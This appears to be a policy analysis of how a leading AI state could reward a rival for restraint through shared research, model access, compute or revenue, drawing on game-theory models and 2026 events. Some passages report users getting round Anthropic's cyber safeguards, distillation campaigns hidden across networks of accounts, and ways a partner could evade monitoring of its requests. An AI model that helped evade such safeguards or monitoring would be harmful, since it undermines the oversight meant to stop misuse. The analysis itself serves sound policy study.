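Each time a state pushes the frontier forward, there is a fixed chance that the advance is a final breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. The first state to reach it gets a benefit in every later period while the other bears a cost, and neither makes any further decisions. Until then, the state that is ahead also decides at the end of each period how many of its advances to pass on.

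In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older advance, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds an advance it owes, or the laggard does any research, both states race from then on.

The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gains a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both gain from fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

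Whether the states keep the deal depends on the gap. Stafford and Trager work through a case in which each state weights the next period at 0.95 (the discount factor) and research produces a discovery 40% of the time. Each ordinary advance yields 0.9 units of benefit per period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 unit per period and losing is worth −4. In each period, a state's research also causes each side an expected accident harm of 0.25.

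The table shows what each state expects from its choices in this case, calculated from the model's equations. It leaves out the value of the advances each state already has. The leader's figures apply just after it has made a discovery, when it owes the laggard an advance.

| Gap, in advances | Laggard stays out | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
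| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard breaks the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of 2, both states keep it. At 3 or more, the leader breaks it. When the leader hands over an older advance, it loses half of that advance's benefit, or 0.45 units a period, which adds up to 8.55 over all later periods. A leader 3 steps ahead avoids this loss by withholding the advance, and it has little to fear from a rival that is unlikely to catch up.

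Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap can be neither too small nor too large. It contradicts the intuition that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead. They find that the intuition holds in some cases, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect, but only when ordinary advances are not worth too much.

High stakes can help the deal. If the loser of the race loses 1 unit a period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap. The laggard will stay out even when it is just one step behind, but the leader has less to lose from a race and always prefers to withhold. As the loss grows, the leader becomes willing to share at larger gaps, until the gaps it accepts overlap with those the laggard accepts.

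### When ordinary AI becomes more valuable

For an indexed dividend, the most important result is Stafford and Trager's finding that the range of gaps at which both states keep the deal shrinks as ordinary advances become more valuable. Above some value, the deal fails at every gap. Both states are more tempted to cheat when advances are worth more, because the laggard wants to make its own and the leader gives up more with each one it shares.

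Their example uses a benefit of 0.9 units per advance. Changing only this value and solving the same equations again shows how quickly the range closes.

| Benefit of one advance, per period | Gaps at which both states keep the deal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

The laggard needs a gap of at least 2 throughout, while the leader goes from having no limit to a limit of one step.

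This differs from the earlier arithmetic, in which a dividend that grows as fast as the temptation keeps working. Shared knowledge is automatically an indexed dividend, because it becomes more valuable to the laggard as AI's value rises. But in this model a shared advance moves half of its benefit from the leader to the laggard, so the leader's loss from sharing rises by the same amount. Indexing therefore gives the laggard more reason to stay in the deal and the leader less.

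The benefits of winning and the harm from losing would probably grow too. If both grow as fast as the benefit of ordinary advances, while research expenses and the harm from accidents stay the same, the deal in the worked case still fails once all three have grown by about a fifth. If research expenses and accident harm also grow at that rate, the outcome doesn't change, because only the units are different. So the deal lasts only if the dangers and expense of racing keep up with its rewards. They may well do so for AI, since training runs have become more expensive and more capable systems could cause worse accidents, but negotiators could not assume it.

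### When the leader no longer needs to pay

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. This seems safer because the leader keeps its discoveries and extends its lead, but Stafford and Trager found that the growing lead can make the deal break down.

While the payments continue, the leader does research and the laggard does not, so the gap widens. The further behind the laggard falls, the less it could gain by returning to the race, and the less the leader will pay to keep it out. At some gap the laggard would stay out even without payment, so the leader can stop paying at no loss. The laggard expects this and does better by breaking the deal shortly before the gap gets that large. The deal therefore unravels backwards, as a deal with a fixed dividend does when the temptation to break it grows.

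A single large payment at the start doesn't solve the problem either, since the laggard could take the money and continue its research. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because the laggard's ability to return to the race grows with the leader's capability, which always gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

The main danger of sharing knowledge is that a laggard that can credibly threaten to restart its programme can also break out of the agreement.

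Access to AI through an API is more like money in this respect. Stafford and Trager mention it as another way for a leader to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. A state that used its rival's models for ten years might become richer, but not necessarily better at building its own. Unless it kept up its research skills some other way, its threat to leave would weaken, and the leader would have less reason to keep providing access.

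Payments don't always unravel. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect many years of payments before the gap gets too large, and may prefer to take them. Stafford and Trager found that the cases where knowledge sharing works but payments fail are mainly those where ordinary discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is far off. The laggard can then predict quite accurately when the payments will stop.

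In other cases, payments work and knowledge sharing does not. In the worked case above, where each advance is worth 0.9 units a period, a laggard with no hope of winning still profits from research, because a period of research has an expected gain of 3.4 units and costs 1.25, including accidents. The laggard will therefore race however far behind it falls, so it always remains a threat. Solving the equations with a payment of 3 units a period shows that both states would keep the deal at any gap of 3 or more, where knowledge sharing fails. If an advance were worth less than about 0.33, a distant laggard would give up on its own, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying.

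In this version of the model, more valuable ordinary advances make a knowledge-sharing deal harder to keep, but they help sustain payments by keeping the laggard's threat credible. The payments have to grow faster than the value of AI, though, because the research cost that the laggard saves by staying out doesn't change. For a distant laggard, the smallest payment that works is about 2.2 units a period when an advance is worth 0.9, and about 5.6 when it is worth twice that. The saved research cost and the reduction in accidents add up to only 1.5 units a period, however valuable AI becomes. Once an advance is worth more than about 4 units, the leader gains more by skipping a payment than it would lose in the race that follows.

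These calculations assume that the laggard always has enough money for research, so paying it does not make it a stronger competitor. But a real AI laggard can spend the money on chips and engineers, so large payments could finance the breakout they are meant to prevent.

The model also assumes that a laggard can return to the race at full strength after any number of years out of it. A study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, gives reasons to doubt this. It analyses when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting constraint on a rival's ability to compete, and it tracks gaps in technological quality, hardware capacity and how intensively each economy uses AI. Sharing discoveries keeps only the gap in knowledge constant. A laggard that received every paper on schedule but built no data centres could still reach the point where the leader no longer needed its cooperation. To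 preserve the laggard's threat to resume racing, a knowledge dividend might have to come with permission to build and operate computing capacity, which would make a breakout faster.

### When one side cannot see the other

The basic model assumes that each state knows exactly what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two variants. In each, one of the two states cannot see what the other is doing.

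In the variant with hidden research, the laggard can work in secret while it collects the leader's older discoveries. Using its own discoveries would reveal that it has cheated, so it gains nothing from them until it chooses to race openly. Secret experiments may also cause an accident, which would expose it. But if its research goes well, it might reach the breakthrough first, and if not, it is no further behind than when it started.

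For some values, secret research is worthwhile for the laggard, and a leader that expects it will refuse to share at all. For others it isn't, and the deal holds even though the leader can't check. This happens when the breakthrough is many periods away, or when accidents are likely or expensive, because the laggard would then be spending a lot on a small chance of winning while receiving the leader's older discoveries for free.

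Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating could even help. A laggard that could do some research on the side would be more willing to join, and the leader might tolerate this as long as a large secret programme would be detected. The argument applies less well to AI, because research on algorithms is hard to police.

In the variant with hidden discoveries, the laggard can't see what the leader has found, so the deal can't rely on the leader to share an advance after each discovery. Instead, the leader shares one every few periods on a fixed schedule. Because discoveries come at random, the gap between the two now drifts. If the leader has bad luck for long enough, it runs out of advances that the laggard lacks and misses a delivery. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating or has nothing to give, so the deal collapses.

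Such a deal can still be worth keeping when both the chance of an ordinary discovery and its value are in a middle range, and any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. Neither variant covers the case where both states are uninformed, which is closer to the situation between Washington and Beijing.

Detecting a broken agreement late is as much a problem as not detecting it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to slow their AI development to a safe pace. If one firm breaks the agreement and its rival finds out only after a delay, the firm gains a lasting lead before the rival responds and earns higher profits until disaster strikes. With any delay, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race, because neither can do better by slowing down alone. Publishing the capabilities of unreleased models shortens the delay and makes the safe pace easier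 to sustain.

A knowledge dividend could provide some of this information as a side effect, because each delivery shows what the leader could do some time ago. But the laggard would learn nothing about the leader's newest work, where a breach would take place. Information would also flow only one way, so the leader would still need inspectors to watch the laggard.

### Two states, a known gap and a final prize

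Stafford and Trager's model has only two states, but France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier AI when Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025. A third state could overtake a laggard that had agreed to stay out of the race, or copy the discoveries that the leader shared. Under the Goldilocks effect, a leader makes an offer only to a rival close enough to worry it. Before any agreement exists, this gives a state that is too far behind a reason to speed up its research so that it gets an offer.

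The model also assumes that both states know the size of the gap. In the worked case, the deal holds at only one gap, so misjudging the gap by a single step would lead to a race. Real gaps are harder to define. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but a gap in months is not the same as a gap in discoveries. A gap in months can also be measured in more than one way, since the laggard in Gan's model is six months behind but needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

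Governments may also misjudge each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites earlier research in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety, and other research in which a state that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. An honest comparison of capabilities might therefore persuade a state that is far behind to accept a modest dividend, but it might also persuade the leader that it need not offer one.

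Stafford and Trager suggest a way to avoid measuring discoveries. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, and that date could move forward on a schedule. This would keep the gap at a set length of time, which inspectors could check more easily, though the number of discoveries made within the gap would vary with the pace of research.

The assumption of a final breakthrough is the hardest to apply to a restraint agreement. In Stafford and Trager's deal, only the laggard holds back. The leader continues towards transformative AI, reaches it after 25 periods on average in the worked case, and then stops sharing. The laggard permanently suffers the consequences of losing, and accepts the deal only because it expects to do worse by racing. In the agreements that MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose, both states hold back.

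Suppose inspectors could tell ordinary research from research that leads to the breakthrough, and the leader gave up the breakthrough too while still sharing its older advances. The model's equations suggest that, in the worked case, both states would then keep the deal at every gap, including a gap of 1. The laggard would no longer face a loss at the end, and the leader would benefit from a longer series of ordinary discoveries, because research in the model ends with the breakthrough.

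However, the leader's willingness to keep the deal depends heavily on how much it values winning. The worked case sets that value at 1 unit a period, barely more than a single ordinary advance. If winning were worth 2 units, the leader would break the deal at any gap of 2 or more. A government that expects transformative AI to bring lasting dominance would value winning far more than that, and sharing older discoveries would not persuade it to keep the deal.

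Some governments may come to see the breakthrough as a danger instead of a prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. A leading state that believed this would be much easier to restrain with a dividend, because it would be tempted mainly by the ordinary advances it could keep to itself. But inspectors would have to tell those advances apart from steps towards the breakthrough, and in Stafford and Trager's model nobody knows which discovery will be the last one until someone makes it.

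## Sharing access to frontier models and computing power

A leader can withdraw access to its models more easily than it can take back exported chips or research methods. Both the value of that access to the recipient and its usefulness in a breakout depend on the terms.

### The terms of access

The leader can offer a general model or a narrow one, which does a single kind of work such as reading medical scans. Testers can check a narrow model more thoroughly, and it is little help to engineers trying to build a better AI. But its value depends on the value of that one kind of work, while the temptation to break out depends on the value of AI as a whole. A medical model could therefore be a generous dividend in 2028 and a poor one by 2032.

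One compromise is to offer a general model with some abilities blocked, as Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, did in 2026. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find software flaws, and Anthropic lifts some safeguards in Mythos 5 for approved users. Such safeguards can fail, and Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that the US government restricted both models in June after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get round the protections.

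The leader also decides where the model runs. If it transfers the weights, it cannot take them back, and the partner's engineers can remove the safeguards by training the model further. The two governments could instead put the weights in a jointly guarded data centre on the partner's territory. That would protect the partner from a sudden cut-off, but the leader would rely on guards and locks in a rival's country.

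Remote use lets the provider record every request, which is its best chance of noticing that the partner is using the model for a breakout. But it also lets the provider read whatever the partner's ministries and companies send. A rival government would probably keep its most sensitive work away from such a model, so heavier monitoring makes the dividend smaller. The provider can reduce the risk of a breakout without reading anything by limiting how many copies the partner runs at once. Fifty copies might serve a health ministry, while fifty thousand could do the work of a large research laboratory.

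Sharing computing power raises a similar problem, because the chips that run models can also train them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' requests independently. A provider could therefore let chips connect only in small groups. This safeguard would be incomplete, because developers now train models partly on other models' output, and a large allowance for running models could be used to generate a lot of it.

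A rule could also make the partner's allowance grow automatically. If the partner were entitled to 5% of the leader's computing capacity instead of a set number of chips, its allowance would double whenever the leader's capacity did. Chips that go to the partner are not available to the leader's own companies, though, so sharing would hurt the leader most when computing power was scarce.

### An age limit that moves by itself

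Suppose the agreement lets the partner use any model the leader has had for at least six months. In January 2028 the partner can use what the leader had in July 2027, and a year later it can use what the leader had in July 2028. Nobody has to estimate how much AI's value rose that year, because the partner receives the increase as better models. The rule works like the moving date that Stafford and Trager suggest for sharing research, except that the partner can use the models without learning how to build them.

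Let F be what a year's use of the newest model is worth to the partner, and suppose F doubles every year. A six-month-old model is then worth F/√2, or about 71% of F. This percentage stays the same, so the value of a six-month-old model also doubles every year. In general, if F grows at a yearly rate g, a model N months old is worth F/(1 + g)^(N/12).

The agreement has to say when a model's age starts to count. If the count starts at public release, the leader could keep its best model for internal use and the count would never start. Inspectors would need to know when each developer finished training a model or first put it to work. The leader would also have to keep running old models that companies would otherwise retire when newer ones replace them. Stafford and Trager mention another approach, in which the two sides name technical milestones in advance and the leader discloses each one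 on a schedule. That avoids arguments about dates, but negotiators would have to predict which milestones will matter.

### What access adds to free models

The calculation so far includes the model's whole value, but the dividend is only the value it adds beyond open-weight models, which anyone can download for free.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines AI models' results on many tests into one index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the most capable models. In May 2026, it estimated the gap since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

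*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until the next strong open-weight release, and the value of access to frontier models would rise and fall with it.

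The lag may soon widen. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, and in November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that they could fall as much as nine months behind. It cited new American limits on the chips they rent abroad and stronger defences against copying.

The lag also depends on the skill. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for attacking and defending computer systems was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

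If the best free model is L months behind the frontier and F doubles every year, access to a model N months old adds F × (1/2^(N/12) − 1/2^(L/12)) to what the partner could run anyway. When N is larger than L, the access adds nothing. The table applies this formula to the four estimates.

| Estimate | Lag of the best free model | Newest model adds | Model 3 months old adds | Model 6 months old adds |
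|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | 16% of F | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | 21% of F | 5% of F | 0 |
| Barry, October 2026, cyber skills only | 6.5 months | 31% of F | 15% of F | 2% of F |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026, upper estimate | 9 months | 41% of F | 25% of F | 11% of F |

By Epoch AI's figure, six-month-old models add nothing for a state that can run free ones, and even the newest model adds only about a fifth of its full value. If F grows by 20% a year instead of doubling, the newest model adds just 6%, because four months of progress makes little difference at that rate. The laggard in the earlier worked example, where AI's value also grew by 20% a year, needed a dividend of 4 units in the first year against a temptation of 40. For access alone to provide those 4 units, a year's use of the newest model would have to be worth about 68 units,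 more than the temptation itself.

The percentages stay the same as F grows, so an access dividend still grows in proportion to F after subtracting the free models, but only while the lag holds steady. With an age limit of three months, the dividend would disappear if the lag fell from four months to three, even in a year when AI's value had doubled. A safer rule would tie the limit to the lag, for example by promising models at least three months ahead of the best free one. The two sides would then have to agree on how to measure the lag, and the methods differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind by Raschka's estimate, but on the index that Tom's Hardware cites it scores 47 against 65 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

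The best free models China can use are mostly its own. If an agreement stopped Chinese laboratories from developing new ones, the strongest open-weight models still improving might be American. On 3 December the best of those, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. Access to the newest American models would then add about 29% of F instead of 16%. Some of that increase would be temporary, because China could leave the agreement, restart its laboratories and begin to catch up.

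If both sides stopped developing stronger models, as MIRI proposes, the access dividend would disappear. The partner would get the leader's last models once they were old enough to share, and makers of free models would match them soon afterwards unless the halt also covered those makers. Access can therefore reward a state for holding back while the leader advances, or for accepting a slower shared pace, but it gives little reason to keep a complete halt. The leader would have to offer something else, such as computing power for running existing models.

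Open-weight models are furthest behind in cyber security, so access to frontier models is worth more there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, estimated in July that the open-weight GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, while earlier models trailed by six to ten. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks.

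But the leader has the most reason to withhold these skills, and weaker models can already do damage with them. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Who got access in 2026

The clearest example of rationed access is Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to a vetted group, under Project Glasswing, so that members could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 50 organisations had access when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, and the White House refused, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were worried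 about security, but they also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. A government that limits its own companies' access because chips are scarce may find it hard to guarantee a rival country's share.

Parts of the US government were also slow to get access. CISA, the federal agency that helps defend American networks, got Mythos Preview only in June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

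On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need an export licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By 24 June, parts of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

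Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", ARY News reported. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

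The European Union waited longer for access. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, in late May, but the June order blocked it. In September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In practice the EU had access to an older generation, but no rule entitled it to the next model after a set time.

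Britain was among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos, through AISI, but it did not receive 5.1 either. According to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026), a British government source told the Financial Times that officials also feared losing access to future models.

Published accounts of these arrangements do not mention any government promising to restrain its own AI development in return for access. The only commitment they describe came from Anthropic, which Lutnick wrote had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for its models, according to Engadget's report on his letter easing the restrictions. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI, but Chatham House does not describe its terms, so it is unclear whether members would have owed anything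 in exchange.

The June order showed that a leader can withdraw access quickly, as a dividend requires. But it also hit allies that had broken no promise. If recipients can lose access because of a software flaw or a quarrel between Washington and an American company, they will give less weight to future benefits, and the dividend will have to be larger. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the cut-off could persuade foreign governments not to rely on American AI.

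### Learning from the leader's answers

A partner that keeps its access can also use it to prepare a breakout. The simplest way is distillation, in which engineers send a stronger model many questions, record its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so withholding them does not prevent it.

Several American companies say this is already happening. Anthropic has described large distillation campaigns that it attributes to Chinese laboratories including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar ones. Chan (2026), who reviewed the evidence in testimony to a US House committee, says the customers spread their requests over networks of accounts to hide the requests' origin.

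There is disagreement over how much the copying helps. Chan told the committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent. He pointed to the original research that Chinese laboratories publish, and said other likely reasons they stay close to the frontier include efficiency gains, smuggled chips and rented foreign computing power. Tom's Hardware reported that many people believe distillation explains much of the laboratories' progress, though several of the laboratories deny this. The American companies have a commercial interest in blaming copying, and the Chinese ones have an interest in denying it. Neither account includes a measure of how many months distillation takes off the lag.

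If distillation works well, it also weakens the dividend. Suppose a partner with access to the newest model uses it to cut the lag of its own models from four months to two. On the earlier assumption that F doubles every year, access would add 11% of F instead of 21%. The partner would be better at building AI and have less to lose by breaking the agreement.

The leader can make copying harder by limiting the number of requests, watching for patterns that look like the collection of training data, and hiding the reasoning a model produces before it answers, since that reasoning is useful for training a copy. An agreement between governments has an advantage over ordinary sales because the provider would know who the customer was. The agreement could require all of the partner's requests to pass through registered accounts and treat bulk copying as a breach. But a government with a strong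 motive could still collect answers through ordinary users, and monitoring strict enough to prevent this would make the access less useful to honest users.

Offering an older model also reduces the hazard, because a copy of a six-month-old model is unlikely to be much better than the original. But if the partner can already download something as good, the older model barely helps it break out and gives it almost no extra reason to stay in the agreement. A newer model increases both the breakout risk and the incentive to stay. To raise the dividend without raising the danger as much, the leader has to look for uses that are valuable to an economy but not to AI research, such as medicine, weather forecasting or running a power grid.

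### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to reward states for restraint by giving them part of the technology they agree not to develop fully. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses such as power and medicine. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar combination for AI, with technology transfer to poorer countries and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

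Stafford and Trager think the nuclear bargain has arguably worked very well. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise greatly within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager believe civil nuclear help was important in persuading countries like Egypt and Ukraine to do without the bomb, though they also credit the protection that nuclear-armed states extend to their allies. The small number of nuclear states is not enough to determine how much of the restraint came from civil nuclear help.

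In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even less sensitive help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk. For example, the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

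Matthew Kroenig reached a narrower conclusion in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing weapons or with producing the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. He did not find the same link for ordinary civil help, so his results favour controlling what suppliers transfer over ending cooperation altogether.

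In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the treaty's own channel for sharing technology, the technical help that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave its members between 1972 and 2001. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons, even though the help was internationally supervised.

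In all three studies, suppliers did not choose at random which countries to help. A government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so receiving help may partly reflect an existing intention to build one. Statistical controls for threats, wealth and alliances reduce this problem, but they cannot account for a government's secret plans.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that nuclear cooperation gave the United States influence over its partners, and she found that countries that received such help were more willing to commit to non-proliferation agreements. Her finding is compatible with Fuhrmann's, because civil nuclear help can persuade a state to join an agreement and still leave the state better able to break it later. The leader faces the same trade-off in choosing how new a model to share.

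For AI, the results suggest that a leader should be most careful with the counterparts of enrichment, such as training methods, model weights and enough connected chips for a large training run. Remote use of a model is closer to buying electricity from a reactor in another country. But nuclear inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and power reactors usually need much less enrichment than bombs. A general AI model has no similar dividing line between uses, because the same remote access can help one user plan a hospital's staffing and another write the code for a training run.

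The nuclear bargain also illustrates how giving outsiders the reward can weaken the incentive for restraint. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, allowed its members to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. States that had given up weapons in return for that technology could see that India now had both the weapons and the technology. If the leader in AI sold the same access to states outside a restraint agreement, its partner could leave without losing it.

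## Sharing revenue and ownership

A leader that does not trust its partner with models or research methods can offer money instead. It could promise a fixed sum each year or a share of what AI earns. A share grows automatically as AI earns more, and it reduces the reward for winning a race more than a fixed sum does.

### Why a share does more than a sum

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first state to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and has a value V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

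leader: p(1 − S)V − (1 − p)D − I

follower: pSV − (1 − p)D

A state rushes to deploy when leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the state rushes as soon as V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)p).

D does not appear in this formula because a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it waits. Even an enormous danger therefore gives it no reason to wait.

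Suppose p is 0.8, I is 0.8 and D is 10. Without sharing, a state rushes once AI is worth 1, even though the leader expects a net loss until AI is worth 3.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A larger D raises only the upper limit, so the region widens as the danger grows.

The formula counts the follower's share twice because each unit transferred from winner to loser lowers the winner's payoff by one unit and raises the loser's by one. The table holds I/p at 1 and starts AI's value at 1.

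| Follower's share | Value at which a state rushes | Time until then if AI's value grows 20% a year | Time until then if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| 25% | 2 | 3.8 years | 1 year |
| 40% | 5 | 8.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 45% | 10 | 12.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | Never | – | – |

If the leading state gives the other state 50% of AI's value, both get the same value but only the leader pays the cost, so neither wants to go first. If AI's value rises while the cost stays the same, any smaller share only delays the rush.

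Tan does not consider a fixed payment, but the same equations cover it. If the leader owes the follower a sum F whenever the system is safe, the threshold becomes I/p + 2F. A payment of 0.5 and a 25% share both initially raise the threshold from 1 to 2. They differ when the cost of building AI rises along with its value, as the cost of training runs has done. Suppose AI is worth 1.8, so the state waits under either arrangement. If the value and the cost both double, AI is worth 3.6. The threshold doubles to 4 under the 25% share, so the state still waits, but it rises only to 3 under the fixed payment, so the state rushes.

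Progress in safety has the opposite effect. If research raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls by three-eighths at any given share, because the prize is more likely to be realised. A government could therefore become more tempted to break out as its engineers became more confident, and the share would have to rise to compensate.

Tan also calculates how large the share should be, by asking when a planner who cared equally about both states would deploy. In the numerical example, that planner would wait until AI was worth 6, and a share of about 42% makes a racing state wait just as long. If D is 100 instead of 10, the required share is 49%. The required share never reaches half, so an even split is always enough in this model. Nobody knows D or p, so Tan suggests choosing a share on the high side, because deploying too late does less harm than deploying too early.

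An even split does not help if each state thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first reduces its expected harm from a catastrophe by a tenth of D, or 1 unit, which exceeds the cost of 0.8. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and derives it for a race with no sharing. Adding a 50% share to the same payoffs does not change the premium, so the state rushes however little AI is worth. Joint safety testing could do more than money to counter this motive, by giving both governments the same estimate of the risk.

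The model describes a race that has already begun. In a 2025 RAND paper that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead let the two states decide whether to race at all. Mutual restraint can then be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI (a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of being first. A restraint agreement tries to keep states at this stage, before the race begins, when waiting may mean that nobody deploys. Sharing helps here too because it reduces the advantage of being first.

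Tan defines S as the follower's market share, earned by selling its own products. The paper then proposes raising S through a treaty that redistributes the winner's gains. The follower can earn market share without a promise from the winner, but it would receive a transfer only if the winner paid after winning, when the winner may no longer have a reason to.

Tan recommends combining sharing, which makes going first less rewarding, with a deposit, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive. Before deploying, the leader would place money with an independent custodian, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. The paper's formula uses a weaker penalty, in which the leader loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. Under that rule, a deposit of 20, twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, delays deployment until AI is worth 6. Tan concedes that no state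 could deposit twice the losses from a global catastrophe. A deposit of 5 would still raise the value at which the leader deploys from 1 to 2.25, but like any fixed sum, it would need to be increased as AI's value grew.

### What the Windfall Clause would pay

The best-known plan for sharing AI's profits is a voluntary contract for companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit, based on that profit as a fraction of world output. In its illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

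They give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, a total of $488 billion. The other rows of the table use the same rates.

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Payout | Payout as a share of profit |
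|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | $7 billion | 0.7% |
| $5 trillion | 1.9% | $488 billion | 9.8% |
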